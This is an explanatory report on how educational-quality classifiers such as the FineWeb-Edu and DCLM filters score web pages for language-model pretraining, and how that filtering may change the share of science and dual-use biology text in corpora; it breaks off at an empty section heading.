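# How educational-quality classifiers change the share of science and biomedical text in web training corpora

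## Web corpora, quality filters and hazardous biology

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Much of that text comes from the public web, and developers discard most of the raw web before training begins. One of their main tools is the quality classifier, a small model that scores each web page so that the developer can keep or drop it. Several widely used classifiers give their highest scores to clear, explanatory prose like that found in textbooks and encyclopedias. Their designers wanted better text and had no particular subject in mind, but science and medicine are among the subjects that appear most often in explanatory prose. Filtering for quality can therefore also change the mix of subjects in a corpus, including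 how much of it is biology and how much is the small part of biology that somebody could misuse.

### From web page to training corpus

A web page, such as a hospital's explanation of how vaccination works, usually enters a language model's training data through Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots from which developers make most open training corpora. The archive has run since 2007 and had produced 100 snapshots by mid-2024, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024), which describes how Hugging Face built FineWeb, a cleaned web corpus of 15 trillion tokens. *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) estimates that one snapshot contains about three billion pages and 20 to 30 terabytes of plain text.

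Common Crawl stores the hospital's page as raw HTML, with its menus, cookie notice and footer, so the text must first be extracted. The archive also offers a plain-text version, but Penedo and colleagues found too much menu text left in it, and small models did better when trained on text the team extracted from the HTML. The choice of extraction software also matters. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a pipeline from the company BluBridge, compares extractors on the same 10,000 archive files. One produced 54.6 billion English tokens, while the stricter one that FineWeb uses produced 35.5 billion and took about seven times as long, but led to a better model.

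Language and rule-based filters come next. The FineWeb team dropped URLs on a blocklist of adult sites, kept pages that a language classifier scored at 0.65 or higher for English, and applied rules about repetition, stop words and length. About 36 trillion tokens remained. How much text this stage removes depends mostly on the starting data, since most of Common Crawl is not English. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found that an English filter alone left 28.2% of the tokens in a random sample, and a full set of rules left 13%.

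If other sites have copied the hospital's page, the developer also wants to remove the copies. FineWeb's method computes short numerical fingerprints from each page's overlapping five-word sequences, groups pages that are at least roughly 75% similar, and keeps one page per group at random. The team first removed duplicates across all snapshots at once, which left only 4 trillion tokens. This removed as much as 90% of the oldest snapshots, and the text left in them was worse than the text removed, with more advertisements and keyword lists. Presumably good pages stay online for years and so recur from one snapshot to the next. Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens, and a second round of rules reduced the total to the final 15 trillion.

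The FineWeb team then applied a classifier that scores pages for educational value. It kept 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens, about 8.7%, which the team released as FineWeb-Edu. The other well-documented classifier, from the DataComp-LM (DCLM) project, compares pages with a set of reference texts. The project's corpus, DCLM-Baseline, holds 3.8 trillion tokens. In the sample that Mohri and colleagues used, 2.1% of the original tokens survived the whole DCLM pipeline.

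The last step is sampling, because developers rarely sample a corpus in proportion to its size. For OpenAI's GPT-3, filtered Common Crawl text made up 82% of the collected tokens but only 60% of the training mix, based on figures in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered crawl.

### How developers judge a filter

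There is no agreed measure of a good web page, so researchers usually train small models that differ only in their training text and compare their test scores. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) describes a classifier's "quality" score as a prediction of usefulness for pretraining, which is itself only a proxy for benchmark results and not an intrinsic property of a document.

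MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 school, university and professional subjects, several of them biological or medical. Guessing scores about 25%. The test measures whether a model can recognise the right answer to an exam question, and gives little evidence of whether it can write a sound explanation, carry out a long piece of work or help anyone at a laboratory bench. HellaSwag tests everyday common sense by asking the model to pick the most plausible ending to a short story or set of instructions. Its makers chose wrong endings that fool language models but not people, who get 95.6% right. A model can do well on HellaSwag with very little textbook knowledge, so a filter can raise scores on one test while leaving scores on the other unchanged or lowering them. Penedo and colleagues encountered this trade-off and set the cut-off for FineWeb-Edu at the point that best balanced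 scores on knowledge tests against scores on HellaSwag and similar tests.

The same kind of experiment shows why developers went beyond rules. Rules check the surface of a page, such as the share of lines that end in punctuation or the number of repeated characters. They catch broken text well but can also discard a lot of a corpus. One old rule, which drops every line without closing punctuation, removed around 30% of FineWeb's tokens by itself. Rules cannot catch text that is well formed but nearly empty, so our hospital page and a fluent page of mattress sales copy may both pass every rule. *FLUX* calls text like the mattress page "semantically weak content" and says that removing it typically takes a model.

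The educational classifier also appears to produce larger gains than rule-based filters. FineWeb's three best new rules together removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average score by about one percentage point. Filtering with the educational classifier then raised the scores of a 1.71-billion-parameter model from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The comparison is loose because the runs differ in length and in what they average. A score of 37% on MMLU is also not far above guessing.

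### From likeness to Wikipedia to educational value

Researchers were scoring web pages with models before the current corpora existed. In 2019 Wenzek and colleagues at Facebook trained a simple language model on Wikipedia for each of 48 languages and used it to compute the perplexity of every web page, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text. Low perplexity meant that a page read like Wikipedia. The team then split the pages in each language into three equal parts, head, middle and tail, from lowest perplexity to highest. Word representations trained on the English head scored 77.9 on a standard analogy test, against 62.0 for the tail.

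They also noticed that, while journalism and well-written pages landed in the head, some valid text landed in the tail because its vocabulary was unlike Wikipedia's, including chatty blog comments and "very specialized forums with specific jargon". They therefore removed nothing based on the score and left that choice to users. From the start, then, likeness to a reference text reflected subject and register as well as writing quality.

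GPT-3's developers trained a classifier to distinguish curated text (Wikipedia, books, and pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted) from raw Common Crawl, and kept pages that resembled the curated text. This filtering and the removal of duplicates reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) puts the discarded share at about 98.7%.

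Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, have since worked out what a classifier of this kind ranks by. An ideal one gives page $x$ the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)},$$

where the two terms are the probability of such a page in the reference set and in the web crawl. A page scores high when it is common in the first and rare in the second. Nothing in the formula separates style from subject: if the reference set contains proportionally more physiology than the web does, pages on physiology gain from that alone. The experiments bear this out to some degree. When the team used a collection of mathematical web pages as the reference set and kept only the very top scorers, accuracy on school science questions dipped, and they suspect that the selected pages had become too specialised.

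The third step came in 2023, when Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft set out to train a small model to write Python (*Textbooks Are All You Need*, 2023). They asked GPT-4 to rate about 100,000 code files for their "educational value for a student whose goal is to learn basic coding concepts", trained a small classifier to copy the ratings, and used it to reduce over 35 billion tokens of code to about 6 billion. A model with 350 million parameters trained on the filtered files scored 17.68% on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks. When trained on the unfiltered files, it levelled off at 12.19%, even with far more training.

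The gain from filtering is real but much smaller than the title "Textbooks Are All You Need" suggests. The paper's headline score of 50.6% came from a larger model that also trained on textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. The evidence for filtering alone covered one programming language and one style of test. Penedo and colleagues still cite the paper as an inspiration for FineWeb-Edu, where a large model rated web pages instead of code and a small model learned to reproduce the ratings.

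### Model-based filtering in 2025 and 2026

Filtering by classifier is now ordinary practice, at least among developers who publish their recipes. Nait Saada and colleagues call it a cornerstone of data processing. Many newer projects use existing filters instead of building their own. *OPEN-1B* (2026) fully documents a training run of about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% of them from the web, that relied on the quality pipelines behind DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu. In the training mix of *UltraBERT* (2026), DCLM supplied 44.1% of the tokens and FineWeb-Edu another 22.8%. The Italian model described in *ENGGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) took 52%, 48% and 21% of its three pretraining stages from FineWeb-Edu, or about 1.1 of its 2.5 trillion tokens. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German model whose developers wrote the rating instructions in German, again asking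 about usefulness in primary and secondary school teaching.

Larger developers sort pages into quality tiers. NVIDIA scores each page with several classifiers and divides the crawl into five tiers, and for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) it used only pages from the top three. After training had begun, its engineers found that some translated advertisements and small talk had received high scores. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), quality-filtered web text and synthetic text together make up about 49% of the tokens in the first phase of pretraining and 38% in the second.

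The *Olmo 3* (2025) recipe differs from the others in that it sorts 8 trillion tokens of web text into 24 topics before ranking pages by quality within each topic. This produced 480 buckets and let the developers choose how much of each subject to include in the training data. A developer who applies a quality classifier to every page without setting quotas gets an implicit domain mixture, meaning whatever shares of topics and formats result from the filtering.

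Some researchers doubt that filtering will stay useful. Mohri and colleagues trained models on an unfiltered sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Among models with at least 330 million parameters, those trained on the unfiltered text eventually outperformed the others, given enough passes over the data. They extrapolate that the full pool of 240 trillion tokens may outperform its rule-filtered version from about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. The Italian model used $5.7 \times 10^{22}$, so even if the result holds at that scale, it is far from current practice. The comparison behind the extrapolation also did not include a quality classifier.

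### Dual-use biology and the question of shares

Dual-use biology is biological knowledge that serves medicine and research but could also help someone cause harm. Its boundaries are unclear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that whether data is harmful depends on context. Most of what a student of infectious disease must learn would be hard to classify as harmful or harmless.

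Some developers nevertheless want less of it in pretraining. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can screen users' requests and the model's answers. Once it publishes the model's weights, anyone can remove that screening and train the model further, so the developer has reason to keep the knowledge out of the model from the start. According to the same safety report, filtering shows promise for making open models harder to tamper with, and appears to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter that removes text on dual-use topics rather than low-quality text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most frontier laboratories use at least basic data filtering for safety. It also cites evidence that a model that has seen little of a subject can be harder to teach to refuse requests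 about it. Practice varies. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data but leaving tailored detection of individual harms for later.

Researchers usually test whether such filtering works with WMDP-Bio, the biology part of a public multiple-choice test that *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced alongside parts on cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote questions on precursors to hazardous information and closely related topics, and left out sensitive material so that the test would not itself be dangerous. A high score therefore shows that a model knows the surrounding science, but not that it could guide anyone through a harmful project, which also takes practical skill that no multiple-choice test covers. The stated aim is to lower WMDP scores while holding MMLU scores steady, and quality classifiers are popular in large part because they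 raise MMLU scores.

Two quantities determine whether educational-quality classifiers also raise the amount of dual-use biology in training data. The retention rate of a topic is the fraction of its tokens that a filter keeps. The enrichment factor is the topic's share of the corpus after filtering divided by its share before, which equals the topic's retention rate divided by that of the whole corpus. Suppose a hypothetical topic makes up 2% of FineWeb and the educational classifier keeps 20% of the topic's tokens. Because the classifier keeps only 8.7% of FineWeb overall, the topic's share rises to about 4.6%, an enrichment factor of 2.3. A model trained on 350 billion tokens would then train on about 16 billion tokens on the topic instead of 7 billion.

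Quality filters may not shift the share of every kind of biology text in the same direction. The FineWeb team instructed its rating model to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge, so that highly technical pages would not be favored. Such a filter could raise the share of pages like the hospital's while lowering the share of specialist virology, which is the text that worries people who build hazard filters.

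## How the FineWeb-Edu classifier scores a page

The instruction to favour school-level knowledge in FineWeb-Edu came from a written prompt. Penedo and colleagues drew 460,000 random pages from one Common Crawl snapshot of early 2024 and used the prompt to have Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, score each page from 0 to 5 for educational value. Running a model that large over all of FineWeb would have taken far too much compute, so they trained a small model to reproduce Llama's scores. Even the small model needed 6,000 GPU hours to score all of FineWeb. Whether a page enters FineWeb-Edu therefore depends on the wording of the prompt and on how well the small model reproduces Llama's scores.

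### The prompt

Under the prompt, Llama judges whether a page would be useful for teaching "from primary school to grade school levels" and adds up to five points, each with its own condition:

1. The page has some basic information on an educational topic, even if adverts and other irrelevant material surround it.
2. The page touches on matters that belong in education but does not keep closely to educational standards. It may be superficial or disorganised.
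3. The page suits educational use and introduces key concepts from school curricula. It is coherent, though it may be incomplete, and some of its concepts may be too complex for grade-school pupils.
4. The page is highly useful for teaching at grade-school level or below. It has a clear and consistent style, like a textbook chapter or a tutorial with exercises and solutions, and its concepts are not too advanced for the pupils.
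5. The page is outstanding for teaching at that level. Its reasoning is detailed and easy to follow, and it contains nothing complex or off the subject.

Llama then writes a justification of up to 100 words and ends with the total. The team tried several formats and got the best results from this additive scale, which it borrowed from earlier work. The model considers the criteria one at a time and builds up the score, whereas a single rating would have it choose from several predefined categories.

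Penedo and colleagues chose the low school level to hold back technical pages such as the abstracts on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before journals publish them. But the limit on difficulty only takes effect at the fourth point, and a page can earn the third even if its concepts are too complex. Since FineWeb-Edu keeps every page that scores at least 3, it can include pages that are too hard for schoolchildren. None of the criteria concerns the subject of the page or whether its claims are true.

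### Three invented pages

Three made-up pages serve as examples. The first is a mattress shop's sales copy, which includes one line about sleep and back pain. The second, from a school biology site, explains how a vaccine prepares the immune system to recognise a germ, defines antibodies and memory cells, and ends with four questions and answers. The third is the abstract of a research paper that compares how fast antibody levels fell in two groups of vaccinated adults. It names laboratory tests and gives confidence intervals but explains neither. The scores below come from a plain reading of the prompt, and Llama's scores might well differ by a point.

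| Point | Mattress advert | School page on vaccination | Research abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Some basic information | Just about: the line on sleep | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Touches on education, perhaps superficially | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Coherent, introduces school concepts | No | Yes | Doubtful: takes the concepts for granted |
| 4. Like a textbook, at grade-school level | No | Yes, with its questions and answers | No: too advanced |
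| 5. Outstanding and thorough | No | No: too brief | No |
| Total | 1 | 4 | 2, perhaps 3 |

The abstract and the school page cover the same subject, so the gap in their scores comes from how much each one explains. Llama could reasonably have given a 3 to a review article by the same researchers that began by explaining what antibodies do, or to lecture notes for first-year medical students. Under this prompt, research abstracts get low scores more reliably than advanced biology in general does.

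### The small model that copies the scores

To turn a page into something a simple formula can score, the team used Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, a model of about 110 million parameters that converts a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. Developers mainly use such models for search, where texts about similar things need similar embeddings. The team left this model unchanged and fitted only a linear regression on top of it:

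$$\hat{s}(x) = w \cdot e(x) + b$$

Here $e(x)$ is the embedding of page $x$, and the team fitted the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to 410,000 of Llama's scores. The regression therefore uses neither the prompt nor Llama's justifications. It can only take a weighted sum of features already in the embedding, and because the embedding was built for search, many of those features presumably describe the text's subject.

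The sample code on Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier* page, which accompanies the released model, rounds the score to a whole number from 0 to 5, so a cut-off of 3 is in effect 2.5. The code also drops any text beyond the embedding model's limit of 512 tokens, or perhaps 400 words, so a long page's score depends only on its opening.

Penedo and colleagues checked the regression on the 50,000 scored pages that they had held back, treating Llama's scores as correct, and report an F1 score of 82%. F1 combines two rates. Precision, $P$, is the share of the kept pages that deserved keeping, here meaning that Llama had scored them 3 or more. Recall, $R$, is the share of the deserving pages that the filter kept. The formula is

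$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

which is high only if both rates are high.

The reported 82% looks better than it should, probably because it averages the F1 for kept pages with the much higher F1 for dropped pages. Both can be calculated from a table Hugging Face publishes, which compares Llama's scores with the small model's scores for 46,867 held-out pages. The filter kept 3,513 pages, of which Llama had scored 2,679 at 3 or more, so precision is 76%. Llama had scored 4,339 pages at 3 or more in total, so recall is 62%. That gives an F1 of 68% for kept pages. The F1 for dropped pages is 97%, because most web pages are easy to reject, and the average of the two is about 83%.

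By these numbers, Llama's scores would have excluded about a quarter of the pages in FineWeb-Edu, and the filter dropped nearly four in ten of the pages that those scores would have kept. Most of the mistakes are small. Of the 1,660 pages that the filter wrongly dropped, 1,473 had a 3 from Llama and a 2 from the regression. Hugging Face attributes the errors mostly to noise in Llama's scores, which is plausible for pages so close to the cutoff.

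The table also gives the odds that a page with a given score from Llama gets through:

| Llama's score | Share of held-out pages | Share of those that the small model kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.1% | 0% |
| 1 | 56.6% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 22.0% | 7% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 55% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 87% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 86% |

The mattress advert has almost no chance, and the school page has a very good chance. The research abstract has a 7% chance if Llama scores it 2 and a 55% chance if Llama scores it 3.

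Those odds are averages over every kind of page, and academic pages may do better than average. Hugging Face warns that at the higher scores the classifier may overfit to "academic looking content", so it may score scholarly-looking pages higher than Llama would. A result from Penedo and colleagues is consistent with this. Small models trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted scientific papers better than those trained on FineWeb, with perplexity falling from 32.3 to 23.4 on arXiv papers and from 12.2 to 10.2 on another collection of scientific papers. The FineWeb-Edu models predicted ordinary web text worse, with perplexity rising from 14.5 to 18.3. This does not prove that research abstracts got through the filter, since textbooks and papers share a lot of vocabulary. But a prompt aimed at primary-school teaching still produced a corpus that trains models to predict scientific papers better than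 FineWeb does.

### Why the cut-off is 3

To choose the cut-off, the team filtered the corpus at different minimum scores and trained a 1.71-billion-parameter model on 28 billion tokens of each version. A minimum of 3 gave the best average across the team's benchmarks, with the trade-off between knowledge tests and HellaSwag described earlier.

The cut-off also determines how much text is left. A minimum score of 2 leaves 5.4 trillion tokens, about 36% of FineWeb, and Hugging Face released that version too. With a minimum of 4, only about 1% of the held-out pages would pass. The regression is poor at identifying the very best pages. Of the 125 held-out pages that Llama scored 5, the regression gave only one a 5 and most of the others a 3. Pages that good are so rare that the fit pulls their scores towards the middle.

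In *GneissWeb*, a separate team at IBM (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) later compared the two released versions with FineWeb by training 1.4-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens from each corpus. Average scores on their main set of benchmarks were 56.3 for FineWeb, 57.4 for the version with a minimum score of 2, and 58.4 for FineWeb-Edu itself, which supports the original choice of minimum score.

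All these runs are short, though. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024), a paper from NVIDIA, puts FineWeb-Edu at only about 0.2 trillion distinct tokens once near-copies from different snapshots are removed. A developer who trains on several trillion tokens would repeat the same pages many times, and might do better with a looser filter.

The filter seems about equally strict across the years, even though every page that Llama scored came from a single snapshot. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) ran the classifier on 10,000 texts from each FineWeb release since 2015. On average, 8.3% of tokens were in texts that scored at least 3 in the releases before 2022, and 9.7% in the releases from 2022 on. The web may have become slightly more educational, or the classifier may fit recent pages a little better.

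### How much of the score is style

A classifier trained on these ratings could be responding to a page's content or to its writing style, and the two usually go together. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tried to separate them. They had Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep every fact, add none, preserve names and dates exactly, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then compared the classifier's scores for the original and rewritten pages.

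The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 after the rewrite. About 6% of the pages had scored 2 or less before the rewrite and reached 3 after it (about 7% according to the paper's abstract). The classifier kept only 7.5% of pages in Hugging Face's held-out set, so another 6% would nearly double the number of pages kept, before subtracting any that fell below 3 after the rewrite.

In one example, rewriting a tea drinker's note about a cup with chocolate chips in it raised its score from 0.52 to 2.76. That rounds to 3, so the rewritten note would enter FineWeb-Edu although it teaches nothing the original did not. The score of a blogger's invitation to reply to a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79, which would still be too low for inclusion. The score of a classroom activity on binary code, already written as teaching material, barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.15.

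Still, the classifier's decision depends mostly on things other than style. Rewriting raised scores by 0.3 points on average, and a page that starts at 1 needs another 1.5 to pass. More than nine in ten rejected pages were still rejected after rewriting. Some increases are also justified, because the prompt rewards coherence and clear writing. The rewriting probably changed more than style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz concede that automatic rewriting introduces inaccuracies, and their rewritten binary lesson ends with a sentence recommending the activity to educators, which has no exact counterpart in the original. These points do not account for the tea note.

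They also sorted FineWeb pages into 26 subject categories and sampled 20,000 from each. Rewriting the pages raised the average score in every category, and science scored among the highest. A biology page written like an encyclopedia article therefore gains from both its subject and its style, while a forum post with the same facts gains only from its subject.

Some of the problem starts with Llama's scores. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz gave the same prompt to master's students, three of whom scored each of 100 documents. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B, a slightly later version of the model used for FineWeb-Edu. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary pages. They chose documents whose classifier scores had changed most in the rewriting, then sampled them evenly across Llama's scores from 0 to 5. The sample's average Llama score was therefore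 about 2.5, against 1.3 in Hugging Face's held-out set. With so many high scores, some will be high by chance, and a second rater will tend to score those documents lower.

Nait Saada and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about classifiers that compare pages with a reference set. They argue that if a classifier's scores measured quality in general, a model trained on high-scoring text should predict even low-scoring text better than a model trained on low-scoring text, because clean text is easier to learn from. This held for mixtures of clean and dirty documents that they built themselves, but not for text they sorted by classifier score. They conclude that such scores are closely related to similarity of style or subject. FineWeb-Edu's classifier learned from ratings rather than a reference set, so the result applies to it only by analogy, but the rewriting experiment suggests that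 the analogy is fair.

### Later educational scorers

Emami Gohari and colleagues wanted a larger corpus than FineWeb-Edu and kept about 10 of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. Their filter uses two classifiers built with fastText, a very fast method that works from the words in a text, and a page needs to pass only one. One is the DCLM classifier, and they trained the other on 200,000 good and 200,000 bad examples. The bad examples were web pages that a Mixtral model had scored at 2 or less for educational value. Of the good examples, 190,000 were textbooks, stories, blog posts and how-to articles written by another Mixtral model, and only 10,000 were real web pages with high scores. The classifier therefore probably learned a good deal about what machine-written textbook prose looks like.

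The page must then pass at least one of two checks, a readability formula that penalizes long sentences or a test of the ratio of tokens to characters, which is abnormal in garbled text. GneissWeb makes both checks more lenient for pages about science, education, technology and medicine, because Emami Gohari and colleagues found that these pages are often harder to read and did not want to lose good ones. When they extended the leniency to news and business, their models did worse. FineWeb-Edu's prompt, by contrast, mentions no subject and gives difficult pages lower scores.

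Su and colleagues stayed closer to the original. They had Mixtral 8x22B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-340B score the same 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then fitted a regression to each set of scores using the same frozen embedding model. They left out FineWeb-Edu's classifier because its training scores came from Llama, which raised a licence problem, and added the DCLM classifier as a third judge. Each classifier ranks every page and splits the ranking into 20 equal groups, and a page's final grade is the highest group it reaches in any of the three rankings. A page can therefore reach the top group even if two of the classifiers rank it near the bottom.

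To check the grades, they continued training a partly trained 8-billion-parameter model with extra text from each of the 20 groups in turn, then used the resulting benchmark scores to merge the groups into five quality levels. They also stopped applying the usual rule-based filters to high-scoring pages after finding that these discarded 18% of the tokens that the FineWeb-Edu classifier scored at 3 or more.

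Su and colleagues compared the pages that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers each rated as high quality in one snapshot from 2021. Of the 11.4 million pages that at least one classifier chose, both chose only 10%, the FineWeb-Edu classifier alone chose 35%, and the DCLM classifier alone chose 54%. Which pages are kept therefore depends heavily on which of the two a developer uses, which gave Su and colleagues a good reason to combine classifiers.

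## How the DCLM classifier scores a page

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained the DCLM classifier without having anyone rate web pages. They collected 200,000 examples of the sort of text they wanted and 200,000 ordinary web pages, then trained a small model to tell the two sets apart. A page's score is the model's estimate of the probability that the page belongs with the wanted text. The wanted text was all questions or instructions with answers, so the score largely measures how much a page reads like a good answer to a question.

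### From words to a probability

The model uses fastText, which treats a page as a collection of features. In the DCLM classifier, the features are single words and pairs of neighbouring words. During training, fastText learns a vector, meaning a list of numbers, for every feature. To score a page, it averages the vectors of all the features on it:

$$h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of features on the page and $v_i$ is the vector of the $i$-th one. A logistic function then turns the average into a probability:

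$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u \cdot h}}$$

The vector $u$ also comes from training. The classifier computes $u \cdot h$ by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The probability is 0.5 when the product is zero, near 1 when it is large and positive, and near 0 when it is large and negative.

A toy version with invented numbers shows what each feature does. Let the vectors have two entries, let $u = (1, 1)$, and suppose that training produced these values:

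| Feature | Vector | Product with $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| why | (3, 0) | 3 |
| buy | (−4, 0) | −4 |
| vaccines | (0, 1) | 1 |
| why vaccines | (3, −1) | 2 |
| buy vaccines | (−3, 0) | −3 |

A page containing only "why vaccines" has three features. Their products average (3 + 1 + 2)/3 = 2, so $p$ is 0.88. For "buy vaccines" the average is (−4 + 1 − 3)/3 = −2, and $p$ is 0.12. The word "vaccines" adds 1 to both sums, so the difference comes entirely from the words around it.

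A real page has hundreds of features, so a single word rarely decides the result. The classifier uses word order only within pairs of adjacent words, so it cannot follow an argument or check a claim. Unlike the FineWeb-Edu classifier, it uses the whole page.

The arithmetic also takes little compute. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering* that filtering about six billion tokens took 3.6 hours with fastText, compared with 216 GPU hours for a perplexity filter.

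### The reference texts

Half of the wanted examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of about a million mostly machine-written instructions and answers that developers use to train language models as assistants. It covers many subjects, and 18.2% of it is code, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

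The other half came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Li and colleagues joined each question to its highest-voted answer. They kept a thread only if it had at least three comments and its best answer had a score of 5 or more.

The DCLM team drew the classifier's negative examples at random from its own reproduction of RefinedWeb, a web corpus made with rule-based filters and deduplication. These pages weren't chosen for being bad, so a good hospital page on vaccination could easily be among them, and the classifier would then be trained to score it low.

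Li and colleagues took some care to keep the classifier from relying on superficial cues. It could have recognised ordinary web pages by their menus and footers alone if these had remained in the text. The sample of web pages came from an earlier version of the corpus, whose extraction software removed such text more strictly, and the team suspects that this helped. When they tried Wikipedia as the wanted text, they deleted the headings "See Also" and "References" because at least one of them appears in 90% of articles.

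After scoring the pages, the team kept the highest-scoring 10%. Because this share is fixed, a page needs a higher score to be kept when the pool is better, whereas FineWeb-Edu uses a fixed minimum score.

### What the ablations found

Li and colleagues built DCLM as a testbed with a fixed training recipe, so that researchers change only the data. For these comparisons they trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens, a setting they call 7B-1x. Their main measure, CORE, is the average score on 22 tests, each rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100. MMLU scores are not rescaled, so guessing scores about 25.

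| Wanted text | Features | Pages kept | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and Reddit answers | words and pairs | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| OpenHermes and Reddit answers | words only | 10% | 40.0 | 28.3 |
| OpenHermes and Reddit answers | words and pairs | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| OpenHermes and Reddit answers | words and pairs | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Wikipedia | words and pairs | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 |
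| Web pages popular on Reddit | words and pairs | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| Wikipedia, the same web pages and books | words and pairs | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| No classifier | none | all | 38.3 | 25.4 |

The choice of wanted text made the largest difference. Filtering with the mixture of Wikipedia, popular web pages and books, which approximates the one behind GPT-3's filter, gave a CORE score 3.5 points lower than filtering with the question-and-answer texts. All three conventional choices also gave lower CORE scores than using no classifier. Filtering for likeness to Wikipedia at this scale would have removed nine-tenths of the pages and produced a model that scored lower on CORE, though slightly higher on MMLU, than one trained without a classifier.

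The gain from word pairs is much less certain. It is only one point on CORE, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they could not sufficiently explore how much results vary from run to run. On their wider set of 53 tests, the classifier that used words alone did slightly better, with 22.1 against 21.4.

The MMLU column also needs some caution, because several scores are close to chance. The team trained these models before it had found its best settings. With a higher learning rate and lower weight decay, the classifier raised MMLU from 25.5 to 38.3 and CORE from 39.7 to 44.1. The MMLU gain was about three times as large as with the earlier settings.

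Li and colleagues also tried adding the traditional high-quality sources to the finished corpus. In a smaller setting, drawing one-third of the mixture from Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and question-and-answer sites lowered CORE from 31.1 to 29.9. The same additions raised CORE by 1.4 to 2.2 points for three weaker web corpora. Filtering the extra sources with the DCLM classifier before adding them did not help. Scientific papers from arXiv lowered CORE the least, from 31.7 to 31.5.

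### The filters that lost

The comparison with rival methods used models with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 28.8 billion tokens. Across ten datasets, scores at this size had a correlation of 0.956 with scores at the larger 7B-1x scale, so the small models are a reasonable guide to results at that scale. The model scored 27.5 on CORE without a quality filter and 30.2 with fastText, the best result.

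Perplexity filtering came fairly close. Li and colleagues trained a 154-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia, books and academic papers, and kept the pages that it predicted best. This method scored 29.0, and a related one that uses the model's confidence in its predictions scored 29.2. AskLLM, which prompts a chat model (here Mistral-7B-Instruct) to judge whether a page suits language model training, scored 28.6. Each prompt included up to 1,024 tokens of the page. Running AskLLM on a full corpus would have taken a lot of compute, and the team did not pursue it.

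Three methods scored lower than no filter. PageRank, which ranks websites by the links that point to them, scored 26.1 when the team kept the top fifth. The other fifths did no better than a random sample, so a site's centrality on the web does not seem to make its text more useful for training. Removing pages with similar meaning scored 27.1, and a linear classifier on text embeddings scored 27.2.

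The embedding result provides little evidence about FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which has the same basic design but was trained on ratings instead of two sets of documents.

FastText does not beat other filters with every reference set. Seo and colleagues trained it to recognise Wikipedia and books, filtered a mixed corpus with it, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the result. The model averaged 7.1 across 20 rescaled tests, against 8.2 with perplexity filtering. With a model a tenth of that size, fastText scored slightly higher. In *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), which used a different pipeline, a classifier trained on OpenHermes and the Reddit answers scored 51.4, while a rival scored 53.8. The DCLM result seems to come from combining a method that needs little compute with well-chosen examples, and the examples matter more than the method.

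Human judgement was a poor guide to which filter would work. Li and colleagues had 16 graduate students and professors in AI mark 499 random pages as good or bad for training, with three people judging each page. The judges agreed 71% of the time on average. The team measured how well each filter's ranking matched the majority view, where 50% is chance. AskLLM matched best, at about 82%, but the model trained on its selection did clearly worse than those trained on several fastText selections. The fastText filters that produced the best and worst models both matched at about 73%. Li and colleagues suggest that people may choose too narrow a range of text. The sample is small, but it gives no reason to think that filters that produce good models pick the pages people would call good.

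### What earns a high score

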